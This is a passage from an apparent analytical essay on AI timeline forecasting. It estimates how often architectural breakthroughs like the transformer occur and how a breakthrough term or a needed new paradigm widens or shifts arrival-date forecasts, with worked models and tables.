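One event is too few to estimate a rate precisely. The usual way to express the uncertainty is to give an interval that excludes rates at which the observed count would be surprising. If the expected number of events over the fourteen years were 0.051, the chance of seeing one or more would be only 5%, and if it were 4.74, the chance of seeing one or none would be only 5%. Dividing both expected numbers by 14 gives the exact 90% interval for the rate, which is roughly 0.004 to 0.34 events a year. The chance of at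 least one replacement in the next ten years is 51% at the central rate of one in fourteen years, 4% at the bottom of the interval and 97% at the top.

The count also depends on what qualifies.

| What counts as a breakthrough | Events, 2012–2026 | Rate per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| New architecture worth at least 100 times on arrival | None | 0 | 0 to 0.21 |
| New standard architecture | Transformer | 0.07 | 0.004 to 0.34 |
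| Large change of architecture | Transformer, mixture of experts | 0.14 | 0.03 to 0.45 |
| Large algorithmic gain of any kind | Also the Chinchilla rule and reasoning training | 0.29 | 0.10 to 0.65 |

The first row is empty because, in the figures Forethought quotes, the transformer's gain was about 91 times at the compute scale of its introduction in 2017. If the threshold were 10, the transformer would pass on that figure, which is an extrapolation, and narrowly fail on the statistical estimate of 7.2. So researchers disagree about whether even the one clear case was large when it arrived.

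Mixture of experts is a borderline case. Gundlach and colleagues treated its gain as a constant factor of 2. Forethought cites two studies that found larger gains, 7 times at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in one and 20 times at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP in the other. In both, the gain grows with compute. If these studies are right, the field had a second large architectural gain without replacing the transformer.

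The rate also depends on the starting date. Studies begin in 2012 because deep learning took off then, so the year isn't a neutral starting point. Counting from just after the LSTM appeared in 1997 gives one replacement in 29 years, or 0.03 a year, though far fewer people were working on neural networks for much of that time.

The rate of breakthroughs may also depend on compute. Forethought suggests that larger compute budgets make new algorithms worth finding. If so, the rate since 2012 partly reflects unusually fast growth in compute, and breakthroughs would become rarer if that growth stopped.

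### Is the transformer still the standard?

Developers of the leading closed models don't publish their full designs, so outsiders can't check the architecture of every frontier model of late 2026. Public evidence suggests that they are heavily modified transformers. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, observed that big laboratories had begun to accept larger changes to architecture, and gave DeepSeek's redesigned attention mechanism and Google's Gemma 3n as examples. Neither replaces the transformer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has bet that researchers will find another architecture that improves on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs, which suggests that OpenAI had not found one when he spoke. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes him and also says that something will follow the transformer.

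AI researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush have a public bet on whether a "Transformer-like" model will still hold the best results on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Frankle bet that one would. On Manifold's *Is attention all you need*, a play-money market on the same proposition, Frankle's side stood at 64% in April 2026. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) were much more confident, at 98% in October 2025, but there were only 19 of them. One Manifold trader gave up a bet against transformers because they expected researchers to stop searching for architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead. If many researchers did that, the hazard rate would fall regardless of how many good designs remained.

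The result will not change the estimate much. Another year without a replacement lowers the central rate from 1/14 (0.071) to 1/15 (0.067). Frankle could also win even if a new mechanism had produced a large gain, because "Transformer-like" can include hybrids.

### Evidence from other technologies

Because there is so little data on neural networks, forecasters look for similar events elsewhere, and the closest comparison is with ordinary computer algorithms. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) traced more than 100 families of algorithms, each a set of methods for the same problem. For each decade, they counted the families that gained a method with better asymptotic complexity, meaning that its running time grows more slowly as the problem gets bigger.

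A scale-dependent gain is one that grows with the size of the problem. For example, replacing a sorting method that takes n² steps with one that takes n log₂ n cuts the number of steps by a factor of about 100 for a thousand items and about 50,000 for a million.

In the 1970s, researchers improved 34% of known algorithm families. If the chance was the same every year, each family had a 1 − 0.66<sup>1/10</sup>, or about 4%, chance of being improved in a given year. This is close to the 7% for language-model architectures, but the similarity means little because some asymptotic improvements are too small to matter in practice. The rate fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest this happened because some algorithms were already optimal or because researchers had found the easy improvements.

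Individual algorithm families differ widely from the average. *Algorithmic progress in language models* reports that, in the survey, many families stagnated while others improved enormously, and that between 30% and 43% of families improved faster than hardware on problems of a million items. A forecaster can't know in advance which of these patterns neural-network architecture will follow.

AI Impacts searched the history of technology more widely and found ten events, including the first nuclear weapons, that each advanced some measure by more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. These cases show that very large jumps happen, but they are a poor guide to how often, because the search favoured trends in which somebody already suspected a jump.

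The transformer might not meet the lower threshold, ten years' progress, that Davidson took from AI Impacts. If progress is threefold a year, a 352-fold gain equals between five and six years of progress, and a 7.2-fold gain equals less than two. Progress before 2017 may have been slower, in which case the transformer would represent more years. Still, a forecaster who defines a breakthrough by the ten-year threshold could be excluding the transformer, the example most people have in mind.

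### Many small steps or a few large ones

The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that innovation consists mostly of small improvements, and that AI is unlikely to be very different from other fields. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has similarly argued that when many people want a technology, somebody usually builds a slightly worse version before anybody builds a very good one, so the good version is a modest step forward.

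Recent evidence partly supports them. The largest gain that Patel and Han measured came from years of work on collecting and filtering text. *Algorithmic progress in language models* compared progress before and after each year from 2016 to 2020 and found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up.

However, that test could easily have missed one. The difference was pronounced for the cutoff at the start of 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, and small for the other cutoffs. The data before 2017 are sparse, and according to the study, its test had little statistical power and its method can't measure progress over short periods or the value of single innovations. Versions of the model that allowed the scaling exponents to change over time fitted nearly as well as the one with a constant rate.

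An exponential can fit efficiency data well even when progress was not smooth. Suppose efficiency stayed flat for five years, rose a hundredfold in a single step and then stayed flat for another five. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced measurements of its logarithm would explain 75% of the variance and have a slope of 0.3 OOMs a year, so an analyst would report that efficiency doubled every year.

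Gundlach and colleagues conclude from their decomposition that progress is less steady than smooth trends suggest, with long periods of refinement between rare changes of architecture. The small steps they measured together gave less than a tenfold gain, which is some evidence against Hanson's view, at least for model design.

An abrupt discovery can still have a gradual effect. In the example with exponents of 0.05 and 0.06, if researchers find the new design just as budgets reach the crossing point, efficiency starts to grow faster but doesn't jump. An observer sees the smooth progress that Christiano expects, even though all of the extra growth comes from one idea. If researchers find the design only when budgets are 10<sup>5</sup> times larger than at the crossing point, efficiency jumps tenfold.

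The transformer seems to have come later than it could have been useful. If the fitted curves for the LSTM and the early transformer are extended to lower compute, they cross somewhere near 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP, far less than developers were using in 2012. Many more people now search for better designs, which should shorten such delays and make each gain smaller, except where a design's advantage appears only in the largest training runs.

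## How much does a breakthrough term widen a forecast?

Forecasters can use the historical record to make rough estimates of the size and frequency of breakthroughs. The small model below uses illustrative numbers to show how such estimates affect a forecast date, and readers can check the arithmetic with a calculator.

Suppose that very capable AI requires 6 OOMs more effective compute than today's largest training run, and that effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year. Without a breakthrough, very capable AI arrives in year 6. At most one breakthrough can occur, and it adds 2 OOMs at once. Its hazard rate is 0.1 a year, which means an average wait of ten years. Both figures are slightly high, since the standard architecture for language models has changed once in fourteen years, and 2 OOMs is near the top of the estimates for the transformer.

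At a constant hazard rate of 0.1, the chance that no breakthrough has come by year t is e<sup>−0.1t</sup>. The outcomes follow from that.

- If the breakthrough comes before year 4, steady growth has to supply only 4 of the 6 OOMs. That takes until year 4, whether the breakthrough came in the first month or the last. The chance is 1 − e<sup>−0.4</sup>, or 33%.
- If it comes between years 4 and 6, no more than 2 OOMs remain, so the jump goes straight over the line and AI arrives that day. The chance is e<sup>−0.4</sup> − e<sup>−0.6</sup>, or 12%.
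- If none comes before year 6, AI arrives in year 6 as before. The chance is e<sup>−0.6</sup>, or 55%.

The breakthrough term widens the forecast only toward earlier dates. The mean arrival time falls from 6.0 years to 5.2, but the median stays at 6 because the chance of a breakthrough is still below 50%.

### Counting past breakthroughs once

That last result depends on adding the breakthrough on top of the trend. If the observed growth of 1 OOM a year already includes past jumps, the model counts them twice. Jumps of 2 OOMs once a decade contribute an average of 0.2 OOMs a year, so steady growth accounts for only 0.8. At that rate, gaining 4 OOMs takes 5 years and gaining 6 takes 7.5.

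| Outcome | Jump added to the full trend | Past jumps taken out of the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Jump first, then steady growth to the line | Year 4 (33%) | Year 5 (39%) |
| Jump straight over the line | Years 4 to 6 (12%) | Years 5 to 7.5 (13%) |
| No jump in time | Year 6 (55%) | Year 7.5 (47%) |
| Median | 6.0 | 6.9 |
| Mean | 5.2 | 6.3 |

After the correction, the forecast widens in both directions, with a 39% chance that AI arrives a year earlier than the smooth forecast and a 47% chance that it arrives a year and a half later. Without a breakthrough, progress is slower than the trend because past breakthroughs helped produce the trend.

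*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) makes a much stronger version of this claim. It fits METR's time horizons with two S-shaped curves, one for base models and one for reasoning. In this fit, growth from base models peaked in November 2024, two months after the first reasoning model came out, and growth from reasoning was soon to peak too. Progress then levels off unless there is another large breakthrough. But this levelling off is built into the model, as the paper notes, and the curves have more parameters than the exponential they outperform. Epoch's Capabilities Index was also still rising quickly in September 2026. The 0.8 in the small model is a milder assumption and relies only on the arithmetic of averages.

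The size of the correction depends on which jumps the data contain. At a hazard rate of 0.1, a ten-year record has a 37% chance of containing no jumps, a 37% chance of one and an 18% chance of two. If it contains none, the uncorrected column is right, as it is for changes of architecture in METR's series. If it contains two, the steady part is only 0.6 OOMs a year, and the two main arrival dates move to years 6.7 and 10.

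The forecaster also has to define "breakthrough" the same way in the steady part of the forecast and in the hazard rate. *From AGI to ASI* treats designs such as Mamba and S4, whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text, as evolutions of the current paradigm. A forecaster who agrees should leave the gains from such designs in the steady part, but one who calls them breakthroughs should count them in the hazard rate instead.

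If the corrected model allows more than one jump, it gives a 9% chance of arrival before year 5, and the median and the latest date don't change. The mean is 6.2 years, slightly later than the smooth forecast even though average growth is the same. This happens because some jumps overshoot. When 0.5 OOMs remain and a jump supplies 2, the extra 1.5 don't bring the date forward.

Forecasters who adjust their models' results by hand have produced distributions with a similar shape. Davidson left his median takeoff almost unchanged and lengthened both tails. Kokotajlo, at AI Futures Project, kept his model's median date and widened the distribution in both directions, giving a 9% chance of a dramatic change by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that general AI has not arrived by 2050. He did so partly because of possible breakthroughs, but also because he distrusts the time-horizon trend and his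 model's account of automated research.

### Uncertain rates and sudden jumps

Most models get their wide forecasts from a randomly drawn growth rate. A wide enough distribution of rates can also account for possible breakthroughs in forecasts about ten years ahead, but not in shorter ones.

If the rate of progress has a standard deviation of 0.2 OOMs a year, the standard deviation of the total after t years is 0.2t. A value of 0.2 is realistic, since the distributions in the appendix to Epoch AI's Direct Approach model imply about 0.25. If 2-OOM jumps arrive at random, on average 0.1 a year, and can repeat, the standard deviation from the jumps is 2√(0.1t).

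| Years ahead | Spread from an uncertain rate (OOMs) | Spread from jumps (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

If a forecaster tuned the uncertain rate to give the correct spread at ten years, the forecast would show only half the correct spread at two and a half years. People preparing safety measures care most about the first few years.

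Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out the general form of this comparison. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a steady trend plus a random shock each year, with the shocks accumulating. The error of a forecast τ years ahead is then τ times the error in the estimated rate, plus the sum of the shocks between now and then. If the estimate rests on m yearly changes, the expected squared error is proportional to

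τ + τ²/m

The τ term comes from future shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from not knowing the rate. The two are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the record. For a fourteen-year record and a six-year forecast they are 6 and 2.6, so future shocks account for about 70% of the expected squared error. More data would shrink the 2.6, but the 6 is fixed for a six-year forecast.

The same difference appears when an observer waits. If the rate is steady but unknown, and measurement is good, a year or two of observation is enough to determine the rate and therefore the arrival date. Now suppose that jumps are possible and five years pass without one. In the corrected model, 2 OOMs remain, which steady growth will cover by year 7.5. Although the observer already knows the steady rate perfectly at year five, there is still a 22% chance that a jump comes first and AI arrives without further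 warning.

Farmer and Lafond also give a way to check whether 2-OOM jumps once a decade are plausible. They tested their method on 53 technologies by forecasting later costs from past dates, and found that technologies that improve faster also fluctuate more. For a technology that improves threefold a year, as algorithms do on a common estimate, their two fitted curves give yearly shocks of about 0.24 and 0.37 OOMs. That rate of improvement is slightly outside their data, in which the fastest improver, DNA sequencing, got about 2.3 times cheaper each year. The small model's jumps are equivalent to yearly shocks of 0.63 OOMs. Jumps of 1 OOM once a decade would be equivalent to 0.32, in line with other technologies. So if neural networks are like solar panels and transistors, the model's breakthroughs are about twice as large as they should be.

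*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that progress in a heavily optimised field spreads over many subproblems, so a jump in one of them often causes no jump overall. The small model can represent this by replacing its single stream of 2-OOM jumps with ten independent streams of 0.2-OOM jumps, each at the same rate of 0.1 a year. Average progress is unchanged, but the standard deviation after ten years falls from 2 OOMs to about 0.6.

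The same paper acknowledges that a large enough paradigm shift could create a new set of subproblems and a different rate of progress. That is the relevant case here, because replacing an architecture changes what most other researchers work on. Averages over subproblems are also weak evidence about jumps in calendar time. The paper cites Yudkowsky's view that compounding returns could produce an acceleration that looks just like a jump.

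### Published models with explicit breakthroughs

The 2020 research agenda *Forecasting AI Progress* listed modelling discontinuous progress as an open challenge and suggested adapting Monte Carlo simulation to it. Few forecasters took this up. One model, in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, October 2026), adds a random jump term to an equation much like Davidson's for research done entirely by AI.

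In their model, every improvement is a separate idea that arrives at a random moment and multiplies software quality. Better software makes ideas arrive more often. With parameters from an earlier working paper, a tenfold improvement in quality makes them arrive about 2.5 times as often. Without randomness, the equation reaches infinite capability after 16.65 months. This date is best read as marking the end of a very fast takeoff, since nobody expects infinite capability.

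Li and colleagues then vary the size of the ideas while holding average log growth at the start fixed, so larger ideas have to be rarer. This is another form of the double-counting correction.

| Improvement from each idea | Mean time (months) | 5th to 95th percentile (months) | Chance within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | practically nil |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 0.7% |
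| Doubling | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 14% |
| Tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 20% |

The range grows from about two and a half months to just over four years, although average initial growth is unchanged. Most of the extra width is on the late side. The first tenfold idea takes 15 months on average to arrive, and nothing speeds up until it does.

Li and colleagues also prove that, in their model, when every parameter is known, the uncertainty about the remaining time stays proportional to the remaining time. For ideas that double software quality, the standard deviation is 37% of the expected remaining wait, both at the start and near the end. Watching the process therefore narrows the forecast only because the remaining wait gets shorter.

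They call these results illustrations rather than forecasts, which is fair because no data directly measures the size of an idea and the model leaves out chips and experiments. The model is most useful for comparing rows.

Other published models count breakthroughs without specifying how large each one is. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, an economics paper about interest rates, Maresca (2025) assumes that transformative AI requires an uncertain number of breakthroughs, each with an uncertain chance of arriving every month. Maresca chose the parameters so that the resulting dates matched existing forecasts by Cotra and by Metaculus users. The spread of the dates therefore comes from those forecasts and can't be used to measure how much breakthroughs widen a forecast.

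An older "insights-based" model, which Epoch AI included in a review of timeline forecasts from about 2022, counts discoveries at least as significant as the LSTM. It fits a straight line to their number since 1945 and assumes a heavy-tailed distribution for the share of necessary discoveries that researchers have already made. It gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2100 and a median arrival date after the year 3000. When weighting five models, Epoch's staff gave this one 3%. Its forecast is very wide because the number of insights AI needs is uncertain. The model assumes that discoveries follow the straight line, so it doesn't represent sudden jumps.

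### Breakthroughs of very different sizes

So far every jump has been the same size. A heavy-tailed alternative is to let the efficiency multiplier M of a breakthrough follow a power law:

P(M above m) = m<sup>−0.5</sup>

Under these assumptions, half of all breakthroughs improve efficiency by less than a factor of 4, but 10% exceed a factor of 100 and 1% exceed a factor of 10,000, the size of Davidson's 4-OOM gap. The average multiplier is infinite because enormous values, though rare, dominate it.

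This doesn't make a forecast useless, because dates depend on orders of magnitude (OOMs), and the average jump under this law is only 0.87 OOMs. Such jumps have to come about every four years to contribute 0.2 OOMs a year, which is close to the historical rate if we count every large algorithmic gain since 2012. The spread after ten years is 1.9 OOMs, compared with 2.0 for the fixed jumps.

The difference is in the earliest arrivals. The chance that AI arrives within two years is about 0.6% with power-law jumps and 0.1% with fixed ones. Both chances are small, but the shape of the tail matters to anyone planning for the worst case, because that means planning for these early arrivals.

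The model of Li and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Their exact solution for the power-law case gives a standard deviation of 66% of the mean when the exponent is 0.5, compared with 65% for fixed tenfold jumps. They also prove that, among all size distributions that give the same mean date at the same initial rate of ideas, equal sizes make the date most predictable.

The exponent is a guess. With an exponent of 1, only 1% of breakthroughs exceed a factor of 100, compared with 32% for an exponent of 0.25. Forecasters can't determine which is right from one replacement of the standard architecture, and data on other technologies offer limited help. Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of heavy tails in their forecast errors, but many of their series are only 15 or 20 years long, and a one-in-a-hundred jump would rarely appear in one of them.

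### When the hazard rate is not constant

The hazard rate would rise if AI systems took over more of the research and found new paradigms sooner, as Kokotajlo expects.

Suppose the hazard rate starts at 0.05 a year and doubles every year. The accumulated hazard by year t is 0.05 × (2<sup>t</sup> − 1)/ln 2, which is 1.08 by year 4. The chance of a breakthrough within four years is then 1 − e<sup>−1.08</sup>, or 66%. If the rate stayed at 0.05, the chance would be 18%.

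The double-counting correction makes little difference here, because past jumps at the old rate of 0.05 contributed only 0.1 OOMs a year, which leaves steady growth at 0.9. With a rising rate, there is a 78% chance that the breakthrough comes in time for AI to arrive in year 4.4, and one almost certainly comes by year 6.7. The median arrival moves from year 6.7 to year 4.4. Unlike in the earlier results, the forecast moves earlier instead of widening in both directions, because the extra breakthroughs aren't in the historical trend and so there are no slow futures to balance them.

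In the model of Li and colleagues, the arrival rate of ideas doubles when software becomes about six times as good. On the common estimate of threefold progress a year, the rate would grow by about 50% a year. For the rate to double every year, algorithms would have to improve about sixfold a year, and AI would already have to be doing all of the research. Assuming a yearly doubling is therefore aggressive for the next few years, though it might be too cautious for a takeoff.

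Several other departures from a constant rate have the opposite effect. Uncertainty about the hazard rate alone makes a breakthrough less likely. If the rate follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1, the chance of no breakthrough by year t is 1/(1 + 0.1t). In the corrected model, this raises the probability of arrival in year 7.5 from 47% to 57%. This is because very high rates add little to the chance of a breakthrough that is already near certain, while very low rates often produce no breakthrough.

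Discoveries also take time to have an effect. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that engineers have to fit a conceptual breakthrough to existing hardware and software before they can use it at scale. If that takes two years, the breakthrough has to come by year 3 for AI to arrive by year 5. The chance of that is 26%, compared with 39% if there were no delay.

Some breakthroughs raise the growth rate without giving an immediate gain, as reasoning models mostly did. If a breakthrough in the uncorrected model raises growth from 1 OOM a year to 1.5 at the very start, AI arrives in year 4, as it would with a 2-OOM jump. If the breakthrough comes in year 5, it saves four months, while a jump would save a full year. A change in growth rate therefore makes early forecasts uncertain but rarely moves the arrival date much when it comes near the end.

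Breakthroughs might even narrow a forecast. If researchers look for new paradigms mainly when the old one stalls, breakthroughs will be concentrated in the slow futures. For example, if AI is 6 OOMs away and growth has an even chance of continuing at 1 OOM a year or dropping to 0.5, AI arrives in year 6 or year 12 without breakthroughs. If a 2-OOM jump can also occur, at a rate of 0.1 a year and only in the slow futures, 55% of those futures reach AI in year 8 instead of year 12. The forecast narrows because the late dates move towards the early ones, which don't change.

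### Which input matters most

The rows of the table differ in how often jumps occur in the corrected model and how large they are, with repeated jumps allowed. Average growth is 1 OOM a year in every row.

| Hazard rate | Size of jump (OOMs) | Steady growth (OOMs a year) | Median arrival (years) | Latest arrival (years) | Standard deviation (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 0.9 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 1.0 |
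| 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.8 | 6.9 | 7.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.6 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 2.1 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.6 | 6.9 | 10.0 | 3.0 |

Adding a breakthrough term barely changes the median. The latest date depends only on the share of past progress that came in jumps, which equals the hazard rate times the jump size. If that share is 40%, the latest date is year 10, whether the progress came from a few large jumps or many small ones. Doubling the size of the jumps widens the spread more than doubling their frequency does.

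But forecasters know the size of a jump much better than its frequency. Estimates of the transformer's gain from the main experiments and statistical studies run from a factor of 7.2 to a factor of 352, or 0.9 to 2.5 OOMs, which is a threefold range in OOMs. The 90% interval for the rate at which researchers replace the standard architecture runs from 0.004 to 0.34 a year. If jumps are worth 2 OOMs each, the correction rules out the top of that interval, because jumps can't have contributed more than all algorithmic progress. At threefold a year, that progress is 0.48 OOMs a year, so the rate can't have been above 0.24 a year.

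Estimates of how often breakthroughs occur still span a sixtyfold range. At the lowest frequency, steady growth is 0.99 OOMs a year, and a breakthrough term barely changes the forecast. At the highest, steady growth is 0.52 OOMs a year, and a run without breakthroughs lasts until the middle of year 12. The frequency therefore has more influence than any other input on how wide the forecast should be. Whether that frequency is about to rise matters more for the median, which moved by more than two years when the hazard rate doubled annually but by only a few months in all the cases in the table.

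## What if current methods cannot reach the goal without a breakthrough?

If current methods can never produce very capable AI, however much compute developers use, it won't arrive until somebody finds a new approach, and nobody knows how long that will take.

A forecaster who isn't sure whether current methods suffice can combine the two possibilities in a mixture. If p is the probability that they do,

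P(arrival by year t) = p × G(t) + (1 − p) × H(t − m)

G(t) is the chance of arrival by year t if current methods suffice. A new approach takes m years to mature, so H(t − m) is the chance that somebody has found it by year t − m. At a constant hazard rate h, H(s) = 1 − e<sup>−hs</sup>.

Suppose that p is 0.7 and that, if current methods suffice, AI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next six years. If they don't, the hazard rate for finding the new approach is 0.05 a year, and the approach takes five years to mature. The standard architecture has been replaced once in fourteen years, a rate of about 0.07 a year. A hazard rate of 0.05 would fit that record if about seven in ten new architectures removed whatever was holding AI back.

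AI arrives by year 6 in at least 70% of futures, so the median has to come before then, and it works out at 4.3 years. The 90th percentile is the year after which only a 10% chance of arrival remains:

0.3 × e<sup>−0.05(t − 5)</sup> = 0.1

This gives t = 5 + ln 3 ÷ 0.05, or about 27 years. The mean is 9.6 years.

| Probability that current methods suffice | Median (years) | 90th percentile (years) |
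|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.3 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 3.8 | 19 |
| 0.7 | 4.3 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 5.8 | 37 |
| 0.3 | 11.7 | 44 |

Two forecasters who put p at 0.9 and 0.7, respectively, would publish medians only a year apart, but their 90th percentiles would differ by two decades. The median depends heavily on the new approach only when p falls below about a half.

In this model, the median remaining wait can also grow as time passes. After three years without arrival, the probability that current methods suffice falls from 70% to 54%, and after six years it is zero. At that point, an observer who can't tell whether anyone has already made the discovery should expect a median wait of another 14 years, more than three times the median wait at the start.

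The 27-year figure depends on a hazard rate that nobody knows well. The 90% interval for the rate at which the standard architecture gets replaced runs from 0.004 to 0.34 a year. The 90th percentile is 280 years at the bottom of that interval and 8 years at the top.

### How long might the search take?

Forecasters can estimate the wait for something that has never happened by counting the failures so far. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied this method to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asked what someone should believe if they had been in isolation since 1956, when AI research began, and had since learned only how much effort had gone into the field and that nobody had built AGI.

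The traditional answer is Laplace's rule of succession. It treats each year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success, and after n failures it puts the chance of success in the next trial at 1/(n + 2). Counting from 1956, there had been 64 failures by 2020, so the chance of AGI was 1/66 for the next year and about 20% by 2036. But in 1956 the same rule would have put the chance of AGI at 50% within one year and 91% within ten.

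Davidson replaced it with a more general rule:

chance that the next trial succeeds = 1/(N + n/v)

It has four inputs.

- The first-trial probability, 1/N, is the chance of success before any failures. Davidson's central value is 1/300 a year, with a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100.
- The number of virtual successes, v, controls how quickly failures lower the chance. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1.
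- The start date determines how many failures to count. He mostly uses 1956, with some weight on 2000.
- A trial can be a calendar year, or a set percentage increase in either total research effort or the compute behind the largest AI systems.

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1. With N at 300 and v at 1, the chance of success in the next year after 64 years without success is 1/364. The chance of no success in sixteen more years is 363/379, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 4%. The 64 years lower the yearly chance by less than a fifth, because they are little evidence to someone who always expected the work to take centuries.

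This table gives Davidson's probabilities of AGI by 2036.

| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Compute | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The lower rows show higher probabilities because he expected research effort and compute to grow quickly, which means more trials each year. After weighting the versions and assigning a 10% chance to AGI being impossible, he estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and a 20% chance by 2100 (range 5% to 35%).

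Davidson chose the first-trial probability, the input that matters most, by loose analogy. One comparison was with eleven ambitious goals that scientists had set for their fields and reached, with a median completion time of 75 years. He called all such arguments fairly weak. A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a 2022 guide to the report, called the method useless because no event in the history of AI is clearly a "first trial". In the report, Davidson argues that the trials are only a convenient way to produce a distribution and that the inputs determine the results. He also tried models in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. After a few decades, the yearly chance of success in these models was within a factor of two of that in his trial-based model.

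A more serious problem is that the method deliberately ignores how close AI systems already are to the goal. That was reasonable for a starting point in 2021, but the 8% doesn't help predict the date now that forecasters can measure and extrapolate capabilities. Davidson himself moved to the compute-based takeoff model.

The rule is better suited to the part of the mixture in which current methods fail, since nobody can measure the distance to an unknown discovery. Suppose the chance of finding the new approach is 5% this year and v is 1. Each year without success is evidence that the discovery is hard, so the chance falls to 1/21, then 1/22 and so on. The chance of no discovery in n years is then 19/(19 + n), and the mixture's 90th percentile for arrival is 43 years, compared with 27 if the chance stayed at 5%.

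Scott Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a simpler rule with the same mathematical form, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. Under this rule, something that has lasted T years has an even chance of lasting another T. The transformer appeared nine years before he wrote, so he expects an equally important advance in about nine years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. He dates deep learning to 2010, so he expects an advance of that importance in about sixteen years, with a 25% chance that it comes within five. He concludes that needing a new paradigm is no reason to assume AGI is indefinitely far away.

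That is right, but the same law also gives a 25% chance that the next transformer-sized advance takes more than 27 years, and a 25% chance that the next one on the scale of deep learning takes more than 48. Alexander thinks the wait will be shorter than the law implies because the number of AI researchers keeps growing.

He also expects the search to speed up if scaling stops working. Laboratories have little reason to risk money on new paradigms while larger models keep improving. If the improvement stopped, he thinks they would try the proposals they already have and find one that works after a few months of confusion. Nobody has tested this prediction, which assumes that a workable proposal already exists. A milder version would raise the hazard rate from 0.05 to 0.2 in year 6, when the failure of current methods becomes clear.

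| How the discovery arrives (p = 0.7, 5 years to mature) | 90th percentile (years) |
|---|---|
| Rate rises from 0.05 to 0.2 in year 6 | 15 |
| Lindy's Law, for an advance like the transformer | 23 |
| Constant rate of 0.05 | 27 |
| Lindy's Law, for an advance like deep learning | 37 |
| Davidson's rule, starting at 0.05 | 43 |
| Two discoveries in sequence, each at a rate of 0.05 | 51 |

The median is 4.3 years in every row, because no new approach can mature before year 5.

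### Who thinks AI needs a new approach?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks large language models (LLMs) are the wrong route to AGI because a system that learns mainly by predicting text can't acquire a working understanding of the physical world. According to Astral Codex Ten, he thinks the first AGI may still use deep learning. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the field, expects the first AGI to combine deep learning with something else. LeCun's view requires a smaller change from current methods, so a forecaster who agrees with him should probably use a higher hazard rate for the breakthrough than one who agrees with Marcus.

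Some people who build language models also expect to need new ideas. The blog post *AGI, ASI, A*I* quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying "maybe there's one or two big innovations needed", and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who doubts that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. But Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, judged from the pace of improvement that AI would reach the goal by 2026 or 2027. Academics seem more doubtful. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* describes a survey of 475 people, two thirds of them from universities, for a panel that finished its work in spring 2025.

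Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies the brain as a guide to future AI, takes a much more radical position. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that LLMs will never reach superintelligence, even with further training methods. His test is whether AI can found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue with no human help.

Byrnes expects a different learning algorithm to succeed, and he cites the human brain as evidence that one exists. The cortex is a fairly uniform structure that repeats about a hundred million times, and its design has to fit in a small genome. Without any change to that design, humans learned to farm, do science and build rockets, none of which evolution had prepared them for. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that researchers haven't found.

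He expects that once they find it, training will need about as much computing power as one gaming graphics card provides. He puts the total at less than a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, or below about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. That is almost six orders of magnitude below the median of Cotra's lifetime anchor. If he is right, tens of thousands of groups could afford the training run, and the date would depend almost entirely on when the discovery comes rather than on the growth of compute.

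Byrnes gives "probably 5 to 25 years" for that wait and stresses that nobody knows. If "probably" means an even chance, his range fits a constant hazard rate of about 0.056 a year, which puts a quarter of the probability before year 5 and a quarter after year 25. That rate is close to the 0.05 in the mixture. A constant rate can put at most 54% of the probability between years 5 and 25, so a forecaster who is more confident than that in the range needs a rate that starts low and rises.

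Byrnes considers the objection that somebody would already have found such a valuable algorithm. He concedes that overlooked breakthroughs of this size are rare, but points out that people took a long time to put wheels on suitcases. The Riemann hypothesis in mathematics has also stayed open despite a million-dollar prize. These examples show that a simple idea can stay hidden, but they aren't evidence that one is hidden here. The brain shows that a better learning algorithm exists, but that algorithm may not be simple enough to find soon. Byrnes also states his belief that LLMs will fall short without arguing for it in the essay, and he expects events to settle the question fairly soon.

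### How quickly would a new approach mature?

The five years in the mixture match the gap between the transformer in 2017 and ChatGPT in 2022. Alexander thinks the next gap will be shorter, because developers spent most of those five years scaling up and now have the chips.

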